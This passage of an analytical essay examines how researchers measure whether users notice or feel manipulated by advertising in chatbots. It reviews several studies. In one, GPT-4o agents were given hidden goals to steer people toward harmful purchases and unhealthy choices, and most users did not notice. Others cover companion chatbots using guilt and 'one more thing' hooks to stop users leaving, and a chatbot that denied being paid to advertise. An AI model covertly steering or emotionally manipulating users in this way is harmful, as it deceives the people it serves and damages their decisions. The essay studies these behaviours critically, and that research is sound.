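r̄ = α / (k − (k − 1)·α) = 0.42 / (3 − 2 × 0.42) = 0.42 / 2.16 ≈ 0.20

So a person's answer to one neutrality item is a poor guide to their answer to another. The average correlation between items is only about 0.14 for convincingness and about 0.4 for the other three scores.

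If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, a true drop of half a standard deviation in perceived neutrality would appear as a drop of about 0.32 standard deviations (0.5 × √0.42). The same true difference would appear as about 0.28 in convincingness and 0.41 in credibility.

Part of the trouble is that the scales are short. The Godspeed words had a higher alpha than relevance (0.90 against 0.69) almost entirely because there were 12 of them, four times as many items. The average correlation between items works out at 0.44 for the Godspeed words and 0.43 for relevance. Even the agreement among the Godspeed words is partly built in, since participants rated opposites such as "friendly" and "unfriendly", or "competent" and "incompetent". If the neutrality scale had 12 items that agreed no better than its present three, its alpha would be about 0.75.

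Adding items may be the wrong remedy, though. An average correlation of 0.20 could mean that all three neutrality items are noisy. It could also mean that "impartial and unbiased" and "neutral (fair)" correlate at 0.6 with each other and at zero with "opinionated", because (0.6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.20. In that case, dropping "opinionated" would be better, and would leave two items with an alpha of 0.75. The correlation for each pair of items would distinguish these cases.

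### What groups of 30 can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. With two groups of 30 people and the usual 5% threshold for significance, a study reaches 80% power only when the difference is at least about 0.74 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a fairly large effect.

Noisy measures make differences even harder to detect. For neutrality to differ by 0.74 standard deviations on the questionnaire, the true difference would have to be about 1.1. A true difference of 0.5 would appear as 0.32, and the study would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 150 people per group, or 900 in total.

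Holtz (2026), a discussant at the FTC conference who also works part-time for OpenAI, noted in *Generative AI as a market intermediary* that some of the null results might come from low power, although the sample was not small by the standards of research on human-computer interaction. Holtz also suggested making fuller use of the experiment's design by analysing the choice of model and the presence of advertisements as separate factors.

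Combining the two models would help with some questions, since it gives 61 people with unlabelled advertisements and 57 with none, enough for 80% power at a difference of about 0.52 standard deviations. But combining them makes sense only if advertisements have a similar effect with both models, and Tang and colleagues argue that GPT-4o is more effective at advertising. To show this, the effect of advertising has to differ between the two models. A preference for GPT-4o's advertisements over GPT-3.5's isn't enough, because people generally preferred GPT-4o anyway. Comparing the two effects uses all four groups and is much noisier, so they would have to differ by about one standard deviation for the study to have 80% power.

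### "Do you trust the chatbot?"

The fifteen statements do not mention trust. Tang and colleagues asked about it in an open question, "Do you trust the chatbot? Briefly, why or why not?", and sorted the answers into categories such as "Yes, Accurate" and "No, Sponsored". Across all conditions, 120 of the 179 people (67%) said they tended to trust it. Another 22 wrote that advertisements or product placement had reduced their trust.

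The preprint also says that labels reduced trust, but its test gives little support for this. The pattern of answers did not differ significantly between the six groups (p = 0.64). If the groups were alike, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time.

That does not show that advertising leaves trust unharmed. The test had 50 degrees of freedom, which implies 11 categories of answer across the six groups, or 66 combinations of group and category. If each of the 179 people's answers went into one category, the average was fewer than three people per combination, and statisticians usually want at least five. The test also treats a shift from "Yes, Helpful" to "Yes, Accurate" as being as important as a shift from trust to distrust. Simply comparing how many people in each condition said yes would have been more likely to detect an effect.

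Sorting the answers into categories adds some uncertainty. Two researchers developed the categories, and the lead author sorted all the answers, discussing doubtful ones with a colleague. They did not calculate how often two people sorting independently would agree, on the grounds that everyone involved had helped write the categories.

The evidence for the claims about influence is also weak. According to the preprint, participants who got hidden advertisements from GPT-4o were 13% more likely than average to say the chatbot had influenced them, and 16% more likely to say it had changed their minds. If these are percentage points, they amount to four or five people in a group of 31. The groups did not differ significantly on either question (p = 0.27 and p = 0.63).

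Some of the influence also had nothing to do with products. In their slides, under the heading "Advertising With GPT-4o Manipulates Users", Tang and colleagues quote someone who intended to try the chatbot's meal plan. But one of the assigned tasks was to plan a diet and exercise routine, and a chatbot without advertisers would have written a meal plan too. The person's intention would count as an effect of advertising only if they planned to buy or use the promoted product.

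Only one of the nine tests in the preprint's appendix gave a clear result. The groups differed strongly in their answers about whether the chatbot had mentioned any products or brands, and how people felt about them (p = 0.00002). But the control groups' chatbot had no instructions to mention products, so those groups presumably noticed fewer. The test therefore doesn't establish the more interesting finding that people viewed products about 19% more positively when GPT-4o promoted them without a label. The p-value for a question about the chatbot's personality was also just below the usual threshold, at 0.049, which is weak evidence when there are nine tests.

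### What "49% did not notice" counts

The preprint reports that 49.15% of participants "did not notice any ads", even with a label. This figure appears to come from an open question about the label, "Did you notice or click on any 'sponsored' buttons?", rather than from a measure of how well the advertisements were hidden. Of the 59 people with labelled advertisements, 29 (49.15%) had neither noticed nor clicked on a button.

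The labelled groups contained 58 people, not 59. In their slides on the journal version, Tang and colleagues report that 51.7% noticed the label, which fits 30 out of 58. The other 28 people, or 48%, missed it. With a sample this small, the true share who would notice such a label could easily be anywhere from 39% to 65%. The slides also report that 2 people clicked on the label, whereas the preprint gives 4 in one place and 3 in another.

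Participants who missed the label did not necessarily miss the advertisement. In the four advertising groups, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the answers. Someone could easily overlook a small blue link in the corner but still notice that the chatbot kept mentioning Nike. Some people may also have said they didn't see the label because the question asked about a button, and the label was a text link.

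Retellings of the experiment tend to lose the distinction between noticing a "sponsored" button and noticing advertising language. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, Tang and Shin (2026) write that half of the people shown labelled advertisements "did not notice the presence of advertising language", although the question was about "sponsored" buttons.

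The figure of 67% to 88% is limited because participants could notice a brand without recognizing an advertisement. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. That was a sensible guess, since ordinary chatbots often name well-known brands. The share who realized they were looking at advertising must be lower than the share who noticed brands, but the percentages don't show how much lower.

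The conversations give a rough minimum for how many participants noticed the advertising. About 18 asked the chatbot about it, usually to make it stop. One asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and the chatbot said no. These participants had clearly noticed the advertising without being prompted by a questionnaire. Others may have noticed it and carried on with the task.

Tang and colleagues also asked participants whether they could tell if someone had instructed a chatbot to advertise to them. About 35% said yes, 35% said no, and 30% said it would depend on the situation. The question measured people's confidence in their ability to tell. The control groups, whose chatbot had no such instructions, also answered it, and the answers did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.71).

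### Two old models

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are both old models as of late 2026. GPT-3.5 often advertised clumsily. One participant called it "more of a salesperson", and it struggled to leave products out when users asked it to. GPT-4o was better at recognizing users' frustration and put their requests first. If newer models are even better at fitting a product to a conversation, people may notice their advertisements less often than the Michigan figures suggest. But this extrapolates from two models and from differences that the experiment was too small to establish.

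Users have changed as well. One participant with more experience of chatbots found the advertising obvious "because most LLMs do not do that". Now that ChatGPT carries advertisements, a product in an answer is less unusual, but users also have more reason to suspect that someone paid for it. Links are also more common, because many chatbots now search the web and cite what they find. If Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with such a chatbot, the control groups would see links too, and the advertising chatbot might lose any credibility it gained from its links.

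## Asking people whether a chatbot manipulated them

Instead of asking about credibility and neutrality, researchers can ask people directly whether the chatbot manipulated them. The answers are harder to interpret than they seem, because most definitions of manipulation concern how one party influences another and what results, and a shopper in the middle of a chat can see little of either.

### What counts as manipulation

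*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws on three accounts of manipulation that the philosopher Robert Noggle distinguishes. In the first, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. In the second, it tricks people into false beliefs or unsuitable feelings. In the third, it pressures people without forcing them.

How much manipulation a shopper can notice depends on how manipulation is defined. Shoppers can easily feel pressure, such as when a chatbot keeps returning to a phone they have already rejected. But trickery usually works only while the shopper doesn't notice it. Someone who realizes that the chatbot exaggerated a rival phone's faults will probably stop believing in those faults.

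Carroll and colleagues organize their account of manipulation around four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. For example, a chatbot's operator might earn a commission on one brand of phone. In their terms, the chatbot has an incentive to influence shoppers if doing so increased its reward during training. It has intent if it behaves as though it were planning how its words will serve some goal, regardless of what it understands. Its influence is covert to the extent that shoppers are unaware of how it is trying to change their minds. Under one definition of harm they discuss, it harms a shopper who would have been better off without its influence. The shopper can't inspect the chatbot's training or instructions, or observe which phone they would have bought without its influence.

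Covertness is the only one of the four that concerns the shopper's awareness, and it makes asking shoppers whether a chatbot is manipulating them slightly paradoxical. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. On that view, a shopper who recognizes the influence as it happens is being persuaded or coerced rather than manipulated. But awareness comes in degrees. People may sense that a chatbot is steering them without knowing toward what, or work it out an hour later.

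The European Union's legal test doesn't depend on the target's feelings either. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, a threshold that selling someone the wrong novel would fall far short of.

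A regulator applying Article 5 would therefore need evidence about the technique, the decision and the damage. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was a draft, suggests covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. A survey can help show that people were unaware of a technique, but not that the technique changed their decision.

### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

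Researchers who measure perceived manipulation mostly borrow their theory from advertising. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that earlier theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. Their model describes how people acquire this knowledge and use it to cope with attempts to persuade them. They call the persuader the agent and the intended audience the target.

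When a chatbot praises a sponsored phone, the shopper brings knowledge of phones, of the company behind the chatbot, and of persuasion to the conversation. The shopper takes "This one suits you perfectly" as advice if nothing in the reply looks like a sales tactic, but reinterprets it as a pitch after recognizing one.

The shopper then decides how to respond, which Friestad and Wright call coping. Coping can mean resisting the pitch by discounting the praise, asking about other phones or leaving, but it can also mean buying the phone because it is a good one and the pitch does no harm. Either way, the shopper learns something about the company and about how chatbots sell, and brings it to the next conversation.

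Persuasion knowledge can be wrong. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as people's familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. The ChatGPT users who suspected paid placements before any advertising had begun were using persuasion knowledge in this sense, although they were mistaken, according to OpenAI.

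It also includes more than suspicion. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of course notes, people judge both how effective a tactic is and how appropriate it is. These judgements are separate. A shopper may think a side-by-side comparison is a very effective way to sell phones and also perfectly fair. Calling a tactic manipulative is mostly a judgement that it is inappropriate.

In experiments about salespeople, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) found that whether people use their knowledge of persuasion depends on how readily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much attention they can spare. When the motive wasn't obvious, customers who were busy dealing with the salesperson were less suspicious than people who merely watched. Someone chatting with a shopping assistant is also busy, since they have to read, type and compare products at once, so they may well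 spot less manipulation than someone reading a transcript of the chat for a study.

### Scales for manipulative intent and sponsored content

Campbell (1995) wrote the best-known questionnaire on this subject. It measures what she called inferences of manipulative intent, meaning beliefs that an advertiser is trying to persuade by inappropriate, unfair or manipulative means. For example, people rate whether the way an advertisement tries to persuade seems acceptable to them, and whether the advertiser tried to manipulate the audience in ways they dislike.

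That second item combines two questions, so someone who thinks the advertiser was manipulative but didn't mind has no good way to answer it. The combination fits Campbell's definition, which includes unfairness, but a low score can mean either that people saw no manipulation or that they saw it and didn't mind.

Her items also assume that participants know they are looking at an advertisement. Everyone in her research did, but someone who has just planned a weekend with a chatbot may not. Replacing "this ad" with "the chatbot" solves only part of the problem, because the phrase "tries to persuade" still implies that the chatbot was trying to persuade participants.

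Later questionnaires separate more of these judgements. In 2018, Sophie Boerman and colleagues published the Persuasion Knowledge Scales of Sponsored Content, for promotion that looks like ordinary articles or posts. Among other things, the scales measure whether people recognize the content as advertising, understand that it is meant to sell, and know that a company paid for it, as well as how sceptical they are of it and whether they find this kind of advertising appropriate. Adapted to a chatbot, a recognition item might read "The chatbot's answer contained advertising", and an appropriateness item might read "It is acceptable for a chatbot to mention products in this way".

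Averaging those two items would produce a meaningless score. One measures whether participants correctly recognize an advertisement, and the other measures whether they find it acceptable, which is a matter of opinion. Someone who spots every advertisement and finds them all unacceptable could have the same average as someone who spots none and doesn't object to the practice.

### A direct question, a scale or an open question

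The simplest method is to ask people whether they agree with a single statement, such as "The chatbot was trying to manipulate me". The Michigan experiment took roughly this approach, with one item on manipulation. "Trying to" is sensible wording because people can agree without admitting that they were fooled. "Manipulate" is riskier because some participants will reserve it for lies and others will apply it to any sales talk. It is also an accusation, which polite people may hesitate to make about a chatbot that was pleasant to them.

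A direct question also suggests to people that they may have been manipulated. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking whether an AI system changed someone's behaviour may push them towards saying yes, partly through agreement bias. They add that people may be mistaken about what the system did. A control group helps with some of these problems, since people who used an honest chatbot answer the same leading question.

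Using several items can reduce random error and cover different kinds of manipulation, such as pressure, concealment and unfairness, but it helps only if people treat the items as related. In a recent study of companion chatbots, researchers asked people whether a company was liable for what its chatbot wrote and whether it deserved to be sued. Cronbach's alpha was only 0.28, which for two items implies a correlation of about 0.16 (0.28 / 1.72), so the researchers analysed them separately. After an ordinary goodbye from the chatbot, the average rating was 58 out of 100 for liability and 17 for deserving a lawsuit.

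The remaining method is to ask an open question, such as what people thought of the chatbot, and count how many bring up manipulation themselves. This avoids suggesting the answer, so each mention is fairly convincing evidence that the person had the thought. But it misses many people who had the thought and wrote about something else. The expected share of genuine mentions is roughly

share who notice × share of those who object × share of those who write it down

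If 40% of participants notice the steering, 60% of those object to it, and half of those say so, then 12% of participants report an objection (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5). A researcher who reported that the other 88% noticed nothing would be badly wrong, since only 60% noticed nothing. Asking participants directly largely removes the last factor, but it also produces more false alarms.

All three methods can measure people's opinions of their own conversation or of chatbot advertising in general, and the two are easy to confuse. Someone may think that chatbot advertising is generally manipulative but that their own chat was fine, or may like the idea of free, ad-supported chatbots but object to what this one did. People also tend to believe that advertising influences others more than it influences them, which psychologists call the third-person effect.

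In an experiment, randomly assigned groups start out with similar opinions about chatbot advertising, so a question about such advertising in general may get the same average answer from every group, even if everyone who talked to the advertising chatbot noticed what it was doing. A survey in which most people call chatbot advertising manipulative is also weak evidence of how they would rate an actual conversation with an advertising chatbot. Campbell's items fall between general and personal questions, since they are about one particular advertisement but describe its effect on "people" or "the audience" rather than on "me".

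### Covert steering in purchases and personal dilemmas

A randomized experiment with 233 people, approved by the University of Hong Kong's ethics board, combined an open question with a measure of how much the chatbot had swayed people. The researchers recruited participants through WeChat and Prolific and told them the study was about personalized AI help with decisions. About half considered three purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication, and a website for buying clothes. The rest considered three emotional dilemmas: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, and criticism at work.

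For each purchase, participants read a request from an imaginary shopper and four unbranded options. One option suited the request best. Another looked like a scam, with an attractive price and few or no reviews. A third was over budget and had more features than the shopper needed, and the fourth was cheap to buy but came with subscription fees that eventually exceeded the budget. The dilemmas worked the same way, with one constructive response and three that psychologists consider unhealthy, such as blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options out of 10, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

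All the agents ran on GPT-4o and were given the participant's scores on a short personality test. The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the participant toward a harmful option. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the participant chose one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the best option. Another version had the same goal and a list of eleven tactics, including flattery, guilt-tripping and false urgency.

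| | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted harmfully | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| People who found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| People who mentioned ulterior motives or influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Dilemmas** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted harmfully | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| People who found the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
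| People who mentioned ulterior motives or influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

Both manipulative agents had a large effect. For purchases, the odds that a participant ended up rating the option these agents were secretly promoting above the best option were 5.24 times as high with the plain manipulative agent as with the neutral one, and 7.96 times as high with the agent that had a list of tactics. Yet most people called the manipulative agents helpful, and few mentioned an ulterior motive when asked for their overall impressions.

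The 61.4% is a share of decisions and the 13.2% is a share of people, so comparing them doesn't show how many of the people who were manipulated failed to notice. The 38 people who discussed purchases with the plain manipulative agent made three decisions each, and 70 of those 114 decisions shifted harmfully. At least 24 people must therefore have had a harmful shift. Only five people in the group mentioned influence, so at least 19 had a harmful shift and didn't mention it.

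Even those 19 are not all victims. The researchers counted a shift as harmful if someone's favourite changed from the best option to a bad one, or from one bad option to another, and more than a quarter of the decisions made with the neutral agent also shifted this way. Participants who mentioned no suspicion may still have noticed something, for the reasons that apply to any open question. The firmest conclusion is that, across whole groups, the manipulative agents raised harmful shifts by more than 30 percentage points, while only a minority of participants volunteered any suspicion.

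None of the 40 people who talked to the neutral agent mentioned ulterior motives, which suggests that people rarely bring them up when there are none. With so few people, though, the true rate of such false alarms could be as high as about 9%. Five of the 38 people who talked to the plain manipulative agent mentioned ulterior motives, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 28%.

The list of tactics didn't produce more harmful shifts, but more people mentioned influence in the purchase scenarios (11 instead of five). The difference between the two manipulative agents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), but it may be that flattery and urgency made the manipulation more noticeable without making the agent more persuasive. If this holds up in a larger experiment, a perceived-manipulation score would distinguish between two agents that did about the same amount of harm.

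Mentions were rarer in the emotional dilemmas and did not differ significantly between the three agents (p = 0.41), even though the manipulative agents still raised harmful shifts by almost 30 points. Persuasion knowledge may explain this. Most adults have met pushy salespeople and know what a seller wants, but it is much less obvious why a chatbot would encourage someone to blame themselves for a quarrel with a friend.

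Participants also rated how personalized, sound and informative the agent was. In the purchase scenarios, the plain manipulative agent scored almost the same as the neutral one (7.45 vs. 7.58 for soundness and 7.89 vs. 7.92 for informativeness). The agent with the tactics scored somewhat lower, but with fewer than 40 people in most groups, the differences were not significant.

Participants in this experiment spent no money and made decisions for an imaginary person, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own savings or on behalf of a friend. The agents were also more harmful than a typical advertiser would be, because they earned points only for harmful choices, whereas a sponsored phone may be a decent phone. The results are better evidence of how well people detect covert steering than of how much harm sponsorship does.

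### Obvious and subtle tactics in companion apps

If people report manipulation mainly when it is blatant, they should complain more about obvious tactics than about subtle ones that work at least as well. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested something close to this. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most profit from longer chats because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. The researchers said goodbye to five popular companion chatbots 1,000 times and judged 374 of the replies to be emotionally manipulative. A sixth app, designed for wellbeing, produced no such replies in 200 attempts.

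In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Jessie replied with an ordinary goodbye or with one of five tactics taken from real apps, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the same tactics, or a curt neutral reply, and imagined they were using the app. They rated how manipulative the message was and, on a 100-point scale, how much they would want to stop using the app.

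| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Further messages sent (live chat) | Hostile reactions among people who kept writing (live chat) | Intention to quit the app (readers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | not coded | 45.6 |
| Asks why the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 6.4% | 47.9 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 20.8% | 70.0 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.46 | 10.9% | 60.2 |
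| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 4.1% | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 32.6% | 73.8 |

The promise of "one more thing" kept people writing far longer than any other message, and they hardly objected to it. Everyone in the coded sample for that message showed curiosity, usually by asking what the thing was. Readers were no more inclined to quit the app after seeing it than after seeing the neutral reply. The message in which the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm was the second most effective at keeping people writing, and by far the least popular. So complaints depended on how crude a tactic was and didn't reliably show how well it worked.

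Readers in De Freitas and colleagues' study rated all five tactics, even the subtle "one more thing", as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply. They evidently recognized that message as manipulative, but it didn't bother them enough to make them want to leave. Campbell's item about manipulation "in ways I don't like" can't handle this case, because it combines recognizing manipulation with disliking it.

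De Freitas has since put it more strongly, saying in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation that exploits their fear of missing out. The experiments don't test this claim, though it may be true of people in the middle of a chat. The participants who chatted with Jessie answered questions about anger, guilt, curiosity and enjoyment, but not about manipulation. The readers who rated manipulation had one message to judge and nothing else to do. They resemble Campbell and Kirmani's observers, who were more suspicious of a salesperson than busy customers were.

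Studies based on imagined conversations may overstate how much manipulation users notice. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to rate manipulation right after their own live chat, and compare those ratings with ratings from people who only read the transcripts. If the readers saw more manipulation, that would mean the studies do overstate how much users notice.

Keeping someone in a chat for another minute is also different from selling them something. De Freitas and colleagues argue that these tactics fit legal definitions of manipulative design, including the one in the EU's AI Act. The techniques may fit, but the Act also requires significant harm, and in the live chat the most effective message kept people about 80 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye.

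### Whether the scales are valid if they miss covert influence

These results support a serious objection to asking people about manipulation at all, which is that they report less of it when a chatbot hides it better. Such a measure is arguably more dangerous than a merely noisy one, because it gives better scores to companies whose chatbots hide manipulation well.

Defenders of the scales can reply to this objection that the scales measure perceived manipulation rather than manipulation itself, and that people are the best available authority on their own experience. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, readers who thought a message was more manipulative were also more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. All these answers came from the same short questionnaire, so a generally bad impression of the chatbot could explain some of the connection, but it would be odd if feeling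 manipulated did not contribute at all to wanting to leave.

People's views are also needed to decide what is acceptable. Researchers can't tell from purchase logs whether shoppers mind a chatbot that puts paid products first. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) study how far AI explanations tailored to people's own criteria steer their decisions and, as a separate question, how people judge the ethics of doing so.

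Asking people whether a chatbot manipulated them can measure how they experienced the conversation, but it can measure whether they find a practice acceptable only if they know about it. A shopper who doesn't know that the chatbot works on commission may rate the conversation as fair, but that rating doesn't show that the shopper approves of the commission. To find out, researchers have to tell shoppers about the commission before asking, and ratings of manipulation can rise when they do.

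A difference in ratings is also easier to interpret than no difference. If people in a controlled experiment rate the advertising chatbot as more manipulative than the ordinary one, something about it made them suspicious, unless the difference is due to chance. If the ratings are equal, the advertising may have been harmless, people may have noticed it and not minded, or it may have influenced them without their noticing. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help determine which explanation is right.

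## Testing whether people notice that a product is promoted

Researchers can mark each response in a recognition test as right or wrong, because they know whether the chatbot was promoting a product, and which one. Ratings of manipulation have no right answer, because a shopper who felt well treated really did feel that way. Recognition tests also measure whether people notice promotion separately from whether they mind it.

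### Four tests of the same conversation

Suppose 100 shoppers ask a chatbot to help them choose a phone. The chatbot compares four models, praises one because its maker has paid, and displays a small "Sponsored" label. Researchers then ask the shoppers four questions, listed from easiest to hardest. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Correct answers | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
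| Which phones did the chatbot mention? | 80 name the promoted phone | The shopper remembers the product |
| Did you see a label? | 50 say yes | The shopper saw the label |
| Was the chatbot promoting any of the phones? | 30 say yes | The shopper suspected promotion |
| Which one? | 24 name the promoted phone | The shopper suspected the right product |

Of these shoppers, 80% noticed the promoted phone, but 76% failed to spot that it was being promoted. Reporting only one of these figures would be accurate but could mislead.

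Real experiments differ in the same way. In Tang and colleagues' advertising groups, at least two-thirds of participants noticed products or brands, but only about half of those shown a label noticed it. Salvi and colleagues used the two hardest questions. Their detection score for open persuasion was only 17.9%, because 22.3% of participants reported any bias and about 80% of the books those people named were sponsored.

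The order of difficulty is approximate. A shopper can overlook the label but recognize a sales pitch from its superlatives, or read the label without understanding it. People can also remember a label that was never there, so a "yes" to the second question doesn't prove that they saw one.

Some shoppers will answer the last question correctly by guessing. If everyone has to pick one of the four phones, a quarter of those who don't know would be right by chance. So if 40% pick correctly, the share who actually knew is closer to (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%. Even 20% may be too high, because people who don't know may pick the phone they remember best, which is probably the one the chatbot praised. "Which phone was the chatbot promoting?" also reveals that there was a promotion, so researchers should ask it after the third question.

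### Advertisements blended into search answers

In an early test of blended advertisements, *A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR*, Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2024) had the AI systems GPT-4 and You Chat rewrite search answers and recipes to include brands such as Samsung and Nestlé. Participants imagined that they had typed the query into a conversational search engine, and rated how informative and coherent each answer was, from 1 to 6. They could also add comments in a box, the least suggestive way to test whether they noticed the advertising. The researchers then revealed that the answers contained advertising, and participants rated them again and listed everything they thought was advertised.

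Before this disclosure, 60 of the 175 participants (34%) referred to advertising. One wrote that the mention of Samsung "seemed strange and out of context". After the disclosure, another participant wrote, "I didn't realise until it was pointed out".

The 34% may be too low because it is based on unprompted comments, but it probably overstates how often people notice a single advertisement. There were 100 texts with at least five raters each, so the average participant read about three. If one comment was enough for a participant to be counted, people may have remarked on the advertising in as few as 11% of the texts they read (60 of about 525).

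The figure also combines subtle advertisements with absurd ones. Some answers mentioned a single brand in passing, while an answer about organizing a dinner party recommended ten brands and services, from Hallmark invitations to the planning app Trello. One reader called that answer "obviously paid sponsorship". People also disagreed about the same text. One participant called Maggi seasoning in a recipe "an obvious advert", but another thought it didn't seem forced because the recipe needed it.

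Learning about the advertising barely changed the ratings. For general questions, ratings of GPT-4's answers fell from 5.0 to 4.9 for informativeness and from 5.2 to 5.1 for coherence. But participants had rated the same texts shortly before and may have wanted to be consistent.

The lists participants made after the disclosure come closer to answering the fourth question in the table. All five readers of an answer to "What to watch?" listed Netflix as advertised, three listed Samsung, and three listed Disney+. But an answer without advertising could easily mention Netflix too, and once people know there is advertising, any brand name can look like an advertisement.

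These advertisements came from 2023 models, which often struggled to fit a brand into an unrelated text. In a pilot study for *Commercialized Generative AI*, Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to include brands in a summary of Turkey's 2018 election. GPT-3.5 added a promotional sentence at the end, beginning "On a separate note". One of GPT-4's best attempts was to remark that many people had relied on Samsung devices to follow the news. Current models would probably be less clumsy, so the 34% is a historical figure rather than an estimate for late 2026.

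### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Zelch and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate alongside their 34%. Someone who thinks every brand name is an advertisement will be right whenever a chatbot is advertising, even if they can't tell advertising from ordinary advice. Signal detection theory separates readiness to call something an advertisement from the ability to tell the difference. It sorts answers into four kinds.

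| | The person reports promotion | The person reports none |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot promoted a product | Hit | Miss |
| The chatbot did not promote a product | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of people who report promotion among those who encountered it. The false-alarm rate is the share who report promotion among those who encountered none.

The theory assumes that each conversation leaves a person with an impression of how promotional it was, and that the person says yes if this impression is stronger than some threshold. Impressions vary, so an honest chatbot will sometimes seem pushy and a promotional one will sometimes seem neutral. The standard version assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, with the promotional curve further along the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two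 curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between them. The formulas, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If people report promotion equally often whether or not it is there, d′ is 0. A positive c means that they are reluctant to report promotion, and a negative c means that they report it readily.

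In another invented example, suppose 200 shoppers use a chatbot that promotes a phone and another 200 use one that compares phones honestly. Half of each group first read a warning that AI assistants may favour companies that pay.

| | Report promotion after using the promotional chatbot | Report promotion after using the honest chatbot | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 0 − (−0.99) = 0.99 | 0.50 |
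| Warning | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 | −0.50 |

The warning makes people more suspicious but no better at telling the two chatbots apart. The hit rate rises from 50% to 84%, which would look like a large improvement on its own, but the share of people who accuse an honest chatbot of promotion also rises, from 16% to 50%. Sensitivity doesn't change. Out of 200 people, 134 answer correctly without the warning (50 hits and 84 correct rejections), and 134 answer correctly with it (84 hits and 50 correct rejections).

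A study of detection needs a condition in which the chatbot promotes nothing. Without one, a researcher who finds that warned participants identify promotion more often can't tell whether the warning taught them to spot advertising or just made them more suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same argument about testing how well people catch errors in AI-assisted work, because people can do well on a test that counts only the errors they catch by being suspicious of everything.

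### Warnings about biased recommendation software

Xiao and Benbasat (2015), in *Designing Warning Messages for Detecting Biased Online Product Recommendations*, ran an online experiment to test whether warnings help people detect shopping software that serves the merchant rather than the customer. A simple warning made people more likely to identify biased software correctly, but also more likely to judge unbiased software to be biased.

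When hits and false alarms both become more frequent, sensitivity (d′) may go up, go down or stay the same, so a researcher has to calculate it rather than compare the two increases. If hits rise from 50% to 84% and false alarms from 16% to 30%, d′ increases from 0.99 to about 1.52. If hits rise from 50% to 60% and false alarms from 2% to 12%, d′ falls from 2.05 to 1.43, even though both rates rose by ten percentage points.

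Xiao and Benbasat also tested warnings that included advice on how to check for bias. These warnings raised hits and lowered false alarms, so sensitivity improved. The advice worked particularly well when it emphasized what shoppers stood to lose by ignoring it. It seems that people were already suspicious enough but needed a way to test their suspicions.

*Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem* (UBC News, 2018) describes a later study by the same researchers, which found that biased recommendations were more likely to mislead shoppers who did no further research, even if the site had warned them to do some. Checking may also be harder when a chatbot makes claims that nobody can confirm, as in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

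### The FTC's study of labels

In *An Exploration of Consumers' Advertising Recognition* (2017), FTC staff tested whether clearer labels helped people recognize advertisements on search engines and media sites. In a laboratory, 48 people thought aloud as they looked at copies of real web pages from 2014, while the staff tracked their eye movements. Each participant saw some pages with the original labels and others with labels the staff had made more prominent or easier to understand.

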